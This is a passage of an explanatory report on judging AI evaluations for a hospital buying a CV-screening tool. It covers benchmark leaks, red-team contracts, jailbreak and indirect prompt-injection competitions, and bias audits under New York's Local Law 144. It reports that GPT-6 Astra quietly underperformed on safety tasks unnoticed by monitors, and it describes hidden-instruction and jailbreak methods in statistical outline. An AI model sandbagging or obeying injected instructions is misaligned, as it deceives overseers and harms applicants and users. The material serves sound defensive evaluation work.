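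AI systems had already settled several famous open problems by then, so 3% is not an upper limit on what they can do. Adamczewski and Bloom call such successes "a numerator without a denominator" because companies announce the problems their AI solved but seldom reveal how many it tried or at what cost. A fixed list of problems, with every result published, shows how many were tried.

### FrontierMath and its funder

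FrontierMath is also the subject of the best-known dispute over who controls a benchmark. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, so that no AI company could train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). On the same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper in which it thanked OpenAI for its support.

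In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the FrontierMath problems complained in a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor described contributors who had not known about the funding and had assumed that Epoch would keep the questions and answers to itself. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that OpenAI did have access to a large fraction of both. He said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this, that Epoch "should have negotiated harder", and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

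Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. The agreement had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch hadn't done so systematically.

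The main safeguard was a holdout, a set of questions kept back so that a developer cannot prepare for them. Besiroglu's reply implied that one already existed. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that the team was still developing it and had not yet verified o3's 25% score, though he personally believed the score was legitimate. Glazer also promised to test o3 on problems it had never been exposed to. Under Epoch's published terms, OpenAI would receive the 50 holdout problems without their solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that this broke Glazer's promise and called the messaging "muddled".

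Romer has a point, because a company that employs good mathematicians could work out some of the solutions itself. The holdout would still reveal a model that had memorised the answers to the other 250 problems, because its score would be much lower on the new ones. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a slight advantage, since the score of a model that solves a quarter of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

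Several commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that the verbal agreement also had a gap. OpenAI could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to choose between versions of a model. Competitors could not do the same, because they had to wait for Epoch to test their models. None of this shows that OpenAI inflated o3's score, but outsiders had to take the company's word for it at first. Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using more computing power, a better harness or a different selection of problems.

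Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public. It now states on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Buyers can use this disclosure to give OpenAI's scores less weight, but it doesn't make access equal.

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. It released a corrected version in June, with changes to 42% of the problems. The errors were probably harder to find because few people could see the problems. A model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the stored answer is wrong, so the older scores may have understated what models could do. Epoch deserves credit for publishing a correction of that size.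 Outsiders can inspect the 12 of the current 338 problems that it has made public.

### Many private attempts, one public score

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes, so it has no stored answers to leak. Visitors to the website type a question, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers still had some control over the test, because they could try several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. In the most extreme case, the researchers counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

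The best of many scores will be too high even if nobody cheats. The CV vendor might have 27 versions of its tool, all of which would agree with recruiters 82% of the time in the long run. If it tests each version on a different set of 500 CVs, the best will typically score about 85%, purely by luck, and the vendor can put that number in its brochure. This alone could explain the vendor's lead over its competitor.

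Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In one experiment, adding such data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on Arena-style questions. Higher scores might then show only that a developer knows what Arena visitors like to ask. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which builds competing models, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

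LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, said that the paper contained errors and that its rules were open to all. It argued that a developer that chooses to submit more models for testing is not treating others unfairly. It also opposed publishing scores for unreleased models, because the public cannot use those models or check the results. That is a reasonable objection to ranking them, but it doesn't apply to publishing how many models each developer tested. Luck would matter less if a released model's score came only from votes cast after its release.

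LMArena tightened its rules in April 2025, shortly before the paper appeared, after Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 that differed from the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. In response to the paper, it said it would design a new method for deciding how often each model appears. That would address the unequal access to data, but developers could still test many versions privately. A buyer should ask how many versions the vendor tested and get the answer in writing.

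### Who holds the questions and who runs the test

Each way of storing the questions protects against some problems and invites others.

| Test set | What it makes easier | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public, such as GSM8K | Anyone can inspect the questions, find errors and repeat the test | Models may have trained on it, and developers can tune their products to it |
| Private, such as most of FrontierMath | Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen | Errors last longer, and a funder may have access that its rivals lack |
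| Held-out part of a larger set | Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions can expose memorisation | The set may be too small to show a modest advantage |
| New questions for each round, such as First Proof | The answers have had little time to leak | One round may be harder than the next, and writing new questions is expensive |

Whether a benchmark's questions stay private depends on how the test is run. If the designer tests a model through the developer's online service, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and the designer has to rely on the developer's promise not to store or study them.

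It also matters who runs the test, because the tester chooses the settings. In October 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a different setup called a Provider Adapter. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. Both scores are genuine, and the higher one may better show what Astra can do under good conditions, but comparing it with a rival's score from the standard harness would be a mistake.

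The Network similarly says that evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but may adapt the instructions and settings to each model if they want to know the best it can do. Developers usually know how to get the best out of their own models, so their own scores can be informative. A developer's score is more convincing when the benchmark's designer has reproduced it, or when the developer publishes enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.

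First Proof shows how much a designer can control. It ran all five systems itself over four days, allowed each 24 hours without human help, and had 30 experts grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them. It then published the problems, solutions, referees' reports, costs and logs. Only the small number of problems prevents a firm ranking.

Governments are also starting to run tests of this kind. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind data, which they have not seen in advance. It will begin with models that handle both images and text, so the hospital can't count on it to test CV tools soon.

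The hospital has a cheaper option, because it already holds CVs that neither vendor has seen. It could take 500 past applications, remove the names, and have two recruiters judge each one without knowing the original decision. Then it could run both tools on the same CVs, with the settings it intends to use, and count the cases where only one tool was right. For applicants it hired, it could also compare the tools' scores with how well those nurses later did, since agreement with recruiters can't show whether the scores predict performance. It should hold back 100 of the CVs to test version 4.3 when the vendor announces it.

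## Commissioning and reading a red-team exercise

A benchmark tests every product with the same questions. In a red-team exercise, the testers can choose each attack after seeing how the last one went, so two teams may attack the same CV tool and find very different failures.

### The early exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, including those on OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two of Anthropic's Claude models, and sorted 104 research papers by risk and method. It found no agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it or what the organisers should publish. In two cases, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to seek the harmful outputs that were easiest to produce.

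All six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led the developer to hold back the model, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues suggest that in-house teams may never recommend blocking a release because their interests conflict, while outside teams might recommend it but often can't enforce it.

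"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concludes that red teaming is useful, but that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater". The paper's evidence is thin in places because it comes from public documents, and developers may have done more than they disclosed. The paper also lists questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, most of which a buyer can turn into contract terms.

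### Terms to settle before the attack

**Whose misuse?** The hospital's written claim covers only applicants who tamper with their own CVs, so a test of whether outsiders could extract other applicants' data would be a separate exercise. Results can differ greatly between kinds of misuse, even for one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from AISI's red team, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and far less for other harmful requests. (A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.)

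The red team should attack the version of the product that applicants will face, including the vendor's filter for hidden text. Microsoft's in-house team, which has tested over 100 products, emphasises attacks on whole systems in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most red-teaming still focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. At the hospital, a recruiter reads every CV that scores 70 or more, so it would be worth testing whether recruiters notice manipulated CVs that reach that score.

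A second round with the filter switched off is also useful. If tricks work on 40% of CVs without the filter and none with it, the hospital knows it depends on a single defence.

Anyone buying a red-team exercise should ask what the testers have broken before. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security firm Gray Swan's public record of its tests, reports that 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in a November 2026 competition broke at least one model. Someone who hired three participants at random would have had a 40% chance of picking nobody who succeeded, though many of those who failed may have barely tried.

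Some of the testers may be AI models. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety tasks such as red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*. One precaution is to plant a weakness in a test copy of the product and see whether the AI tester reports it.

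The contract should set both the time allowed and the number of attempts, because a person may try five ideas in an hour while a script tries thousands. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT, so a team given only an afternoon might have reported that the safeguards held.

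The hospital's written claim already defines what counts as success in red-teaming the CV tool. With a chatbot, somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

Strict rules like this make a reported success more convincing, but they make a report that no attacks succeeded less convincing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared automated graders with human judgements on 600 responses. The graders wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

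### Repairs and retests

The contract should also specify who will fix the problems found, by when, and who will check the fixes. A case from June 2026 shows what can happen when people haven't agreed how serious a finding is.

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines as a method that unblocks a wide range of harmful abilities. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to keep the model from foreign nationals because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

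Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. Its account is compatible with the clean result, because the testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak and this one was not universal. But the clean result did not settle what should happen after someone found a narrower jailbreak.

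Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for judging how severe a jailbreak is: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A buyer could adapt these. For a tool that scores CVs, a trick that raises any CV's score above 70 and is already on a public forum is more urgent than one that takes an expert a week and works on a single CV.

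Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June.

The hospital's retest should therefore include ordinary CVs as well as the original trick and variations on it. A stricter filter for hidden text might reject an honest nurse whose CV template contains an invisible heading. The hospital should also ask what happens in the remaining 1% of cases. If a trick still worked 1% of the time, someone who could try it 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. (Anthropic says that what still gets through is too vague to help an attacker.)

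AISI shares its findings with the companies. Its red-team leader, Xander Davies, told The Star that they then "try to fix it, report something back to us". A paying customer can insist on a date for the fix and a second test.

### Choosing a provider

| Provider | Good at | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist firm | Running thousands of known attacks and inventing new ones | May also sell the remedy |
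| Domain experts, such as nurse recruiters | Recognising which failures matter in practice | May know little about attacking AI systems |
| Public competition | Bringing in many people and ideas, and comparing products | Participants attack what interests them or pays best |
| Government institute | Testing for severe risks, sometimes before release | Chooses its own priorities and may depend on companies for access |
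| In-house team | Testing early and often, with knowledge of the product | Works for the company whose claim it is testing |

A specialist firm working with one or two nurse recruiters would be a sensible choice for the hospital. The recruiters should attack the tool alongside the firm, since only asking their opinion of it would be closer to the expert probing that OpenAI uses.

Government institutes do not take commissions for red-team exercises, but their published results are useful because the same experts test one model after another. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the later of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain requests. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture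 yet*. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some attack.

AISI can't test a model before release without the developer's cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testers who come in later can still find problems, but the developer can no longer change the safeguards before launch.

In-house teams have the most access to the system but are the least independent. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In-house red-teaming is still better than none, and the hospital should ask for the results and give them to the outside team as a starting point.

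Competitions raise a milder version of the same problem, because developers often help pay for them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Reflection is co-sponsoring a Gray Swan challenge in which people attack its own model, Beam. Such sponsorship pays for a lot of useful testing, and hiding the models' names from participants limits favouritism, but readers should still check who chose the scenarios and the rules.

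### When the tester also sells the remedy

A security firm can earn money twice from one weakness, first by finding it and then by selling a filter that blocks it. The firm therefore gains from reporting a long and alarming list of failures, especially ones its filter blocks, and has less reason to look for failures the filter would miss. If it also does the retest, it is evaluating its own product.

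Gray Swan tests models, and in December 2026 it added a result for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet". This appears to be a version with the firm's own protection. The model had been the easiest of 24 to break in the November competition. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan biased either result, and it publishes an independence policy, but a buyer who saw a large improvement between the two tests would still want someone else to confirm it.

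The people who found a weakness may know best how to fix it, so refusing to buy a remedy from them would often be wasteful. It is better to have a different team do the retest. The hospital could require the testing firm to hand over every attack it tried, successful or not, and have the new team run them against the repaired tool and add some of its own.

### What a clean result shows

The hospital and its vendor agreed on a test in which the team applies each trick to 300 CVs. If a trick's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails on all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so if the trick fails on all 300, 1% is called the 95% upper limit on its success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

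The limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rare failure can easily escape the test and then turn up in use.

| True success rate | Chance that 300 attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |

A trick that works one time in 1,000 would go undetected in the test about three times in four. If 1,000 applicants then tried it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through. Bringing the upper limit on the trick's success rate down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

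Grading errors weaken the result further. If a grader missed 23.6% of successes, as the graders in Timm and colleagues' study did, 300 clean attempts would provide only as much evidence as about 229 graded without error, and the upper limit would rise to 1.3%. The CV tool avoids this problem because anyone can read the score directly.

The attempts also have to be a fair sample of what attackers will do. If the firm tries ten tricks on 300 CVs each, it has made 3,000 attempts but tested only ten tricks. Even if those ten were drawn at random from all the tricks applicants might use, and none worked, up to about a quarter of the others could still work. The report should give the number of distinct tricks as well as the number of attempts.

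### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Large competitions can detect much rarer failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with AISI, CAISI and several developers. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material an AI system reads while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a CV.

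The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which AI agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. Participants competed for $40,000 and did not know which model they were attacking.

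After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The 8,648 successful attempts included some against every model.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 (most resistant) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (least resistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

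At a rate of 0.5%, a team that stopped after 300 attempts would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding nothing. A team that happened to choose only the other 24 scenarios could have run many more attempts and still found nothing against Opus.

Attacks were in some ways easier in the competition than in real life, because participants could see the conversation they were interfering with and knew exactly which action to aim for. They were also harder in one way, because participants couldn't follow up after the agent replied. The organisers switched off the reasoning mode of most models so that models without one could compete fairly. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a company that uses a model with reasoning switched on can't assume attacks will succeed at the same rate. Some of the paper's co-authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all had models in the competition.

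*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models over a month. AISI also supported this competition, and its experts were available to review disputed rulings. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants made every model fail on every type of harmful behaviour tested.

That paper's average success rate of 12.7% is per user session. The rate per attempt is about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). A buyer who compared the 12.7% with the rates from the 2026 competition would wrongly conclude that the newer models were far safer. Even with the same unit, the comparison would be rough because the two competitions used different scenarios.

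### Attackers who learn

The arithmetic above assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Real attackers drop methods that fail and repeat those that work. They also share successful methods, so once one applicant posts a trick online, the next 1,000 don't need to discover it.

In the 2026 competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% also succeeded when the researchers tried them on the other models. An attacker can therefore practise on one product and use the resulting attack on another, whose developer would see only the final, successful attempt.

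Timm and colleagues, who work for or with the nonprofit FAR.AI, measured how much skill adds to red-teaming. FAR.AI tested several leading models in June and July 2026 for their resistance to helping with weapons and cyberattacks. The team collected 67 building blocks for attacks. A computer generated 1,000 random combinations of these, and one experienced red teamer designed another 500. The researchers counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biology or hacking.

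| Model | Random combinations that worked | Expert's combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked about one time in 55. The expert's attacks worked nearly one time in two, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. Anyone who judged the model by the random attacks alone would have greatly underestimated how often the expert could succeed.

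The two clean results are good news about common attacks, and they show that better safeguards are possible. But even if 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so some 300,000 working attacks could remain. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend over $14,000 to find one, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it warns that this is "not a certificate of safety".

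FAR.AI had also helped OpenAI test and improve the safeguards of GPT-5, an earlier model, as it describes in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. This relationship is only a small reason to doubt the joint first place of one of OpenAI's models, because FAR.AI used the same pool of attacks on every model and published its method.

A bigger limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. Such attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A score of zero on fixed attacks is not an estimate of how a model would fare against a method like that.

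Attackers' tools also improve after the test. On 2 December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built to test hacking skills. Applicants don't need models this powerful to improve a hidden instruction in a CV, but the models available to them will get better each year. The hospital should repeat the exercise at least annually, even if the vendor hasn't changed the tool.

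## Bias audits: the calculation and its gaps

Swapping the names on CVs tests only part of the vendor's "unbiased" claim, so the hospital also needs to compare how often real applicants from each group pass the screening. New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish such comparisons since July 2023, and researchers have examined many of them.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces these duties. It can fine an employer $500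 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

Whether the law applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the hospital were in New York, its CV tool would probably be covered, because recruiters only read CVs that score 70 or more. An employer that gave the score no more weight than years of experience could argue that it needed no audit.

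An auditor who helped develop, distribute or use the tool does not count as independent. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for the employer or vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The vendor may still arrange the audit, so an "independent" auditor under this law can be a second party hired by the vendor. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the city neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them.

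Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP's rule gives an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. It might be breaking anti-discrimination laws, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

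### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that decides who moves forward, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the number selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio.

If the tool selects 200 of 400 applicants from group A and 135 of 300 from group B, the selection rates are 50% and 45%, and B's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

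The auditor does this for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out its ratio but must explain why and still report the group's numbers.

People usually judge the ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. Under those guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. B's ratio of 0.90 is above the 0.8 threshold. But the rule isn't the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

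The ratio ignores the number of applicants, which is one reason for caution. The gap between A and B is 1.3 times its standard error, so a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap this large about one time in five. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the gap would be about four standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation.

In a small group, one person's score can change the impact ratio substantially. In DCWP's "culture fit" example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. The auditor could not have left these men out, because they make up 2.4% of the sample and only groups under 2% may be excluded.

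Some tools only give a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. An auditor can calculate this without knowing each employer's cut-off, but few employers will want to interview half of their applicants. Here is how the scoring rate could mislead the hospital, which reads only CVs that score 70 or more.

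| | Women | Men | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 1.00 |
| Score 70 or more | 60 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.60 |

The law requires the first row when a tool only scores people. The hospital should also ask for the second row, because it shows the results its applicants will experience.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the required calculation leaves them out. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) worked out how much these applicants could change the result if they all belonged to one group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants, then the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). If the example with groups A and B also included 200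 unknown applicants, *x* would be 200.

| Assumption about the 200 | B's selection rate | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 135 / 300 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All belong to B, and the tool selected none | 135 / 500 = 27% | 0.54 |
| All belong to B, and the tool selected all | 335 / 500 = 67% | 1.34 |

So B's true ratio could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.34, even though the calculated figure is a reassuring 0.90. At 1.34, B would be the most-selected group and A's impact ratio would be 0.75.

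These are extreme cases. If the unknown applicants were split between the groups in the same proportion as the known ones, about 86 of the 200 would belong to B, and the range would shrink to roughly 0.7 to 1.1.

An auditor can usually do better still, because the tool has assessed the unknown applicants too. If it selected 80 of the 200 and they all belonged to B, the ratio would be 0.86. It could still be as low as 0.55, but only if the 120 rejected applicants all belonged to B and the 80 selected ones all belonged to A, which is hard to believe. The law makes employers publish how many applicants are unknown, but not how many of those the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend calculating that number, and a buyer should ask for it, since it takes the auditor almost no extra work.

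DCWP doesn't let auditors fill in missing data on race or sex by guessing, for example from people's names. This is defensible, since wrong guesses could hide a real difference or create a false one. Employers also can't make applicants answer. But the missing data still makes the published ratio less certain.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no public collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool for one position or set of positions. Some employers had erased an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

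In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so this doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. *Null Compliance*, an earlier study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), collected 386 ratios from 13 reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. If audits each have 20 ratios, and each ratio independently has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits will have at least one low ratio.

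The low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% had no clear pattern, as one would expect if many of the low ratios came from chance variation in small groups.

Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones. Where the number of unknown applicants was available, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds like those above. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the milder assumption that unknown applicants divide among the groups as known ones do. The researchers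 argue that readers of many audits can't tell whether the actual ratios were below 0.8. They don't claim that the ratios were below it that often.

In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio exceeded 1, which cannot happen under DCWP's definition because the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which had described a way of combining data that sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. The law also requires employers to disclose when they started using the tool, but the researchers could not find this date in 86% of the audits.

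Auditors are supposed to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants, and 75% of the reports did. If there is too little historical data, auditors may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. The researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the remaining 9%. DCWP's only requirement for test data is that the auditor explain where it came from.

At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a Python random-number function. Random scores give every group the same chance, so in a large sample the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. The name-swapped CVs that the hospital plans to use are also test data in the law's sense, but they go through the actual tool and can reveal a difference between groups.

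Another auditor wrote in its reports that tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm that a tool had failed. Some tools may have failed unpublished audits, since an employer that drops a tool after a bad audit has no duty to publish anything. A buyer learns little from this auditor's "pass" without knowing how many tools failed.

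Several of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, so they are not neutral about the law. They also probably missed some audits. But they published their data and code, which most of the auditors did not, so anyone can check the counts.

### Pooled results

An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from several employers if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. The employers need not have used the tool for the same type of job. Combining data helps small employers, whose own numbers would be too low for a useful audit. It can also hide large differences, as in this invented example of one tool and two jobs.

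| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Finance | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 180 of 400 (45%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 1.00 |

The pooled audit would show no disparity, although the tool puts group B at a serious disadvantage in finance and group A at a smaller one in the warehouse.

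*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found roughly this pattern in data from pymetrics, the screening company whose "third-party audit" had drawn an open letter of protest. The data covered 4 million applications for 1,700 positions. Dunham reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool had an adverse impact on their group under the four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced these groups at the same rate as the most-favoured one, about 40,000 more applications, or 1% of the total, would have moved forward. The shortfall was concentrated among particular groups applying for particular jobs.

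The study calls the use of pooled ratios alone "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete, interpretation" of the EEOC's guidance, which was written to detect discrimination by a single employer. Calculating ratios for each position separately leaves fewer applicants in each group, so more low ratios occur by chance. That is a real problem for a clinic hiring two nurses, but less of a problem here, because the positions averaged more than 2,000 applications each. A good audit would give both the pooled and the per-position ratios, with the numbers of applicants.

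Pooling also makes it hard to know whose hiring a report describes. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses. The law allows this, but an applicant to JetBlue who read its audit couldn't tell how many of the people in it had applied to JetBlue. The hospital should ask its vendor for results on nursing posts and, once it has enough applicants of its own, results on those applicants.

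### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Few employers published audit results at first. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reported finding only five companies' results by September 2023. Wright and colleagues then led a systematic search of 391 employers' websites and found that only 18 employers had published audits, according to Columbia News Service.

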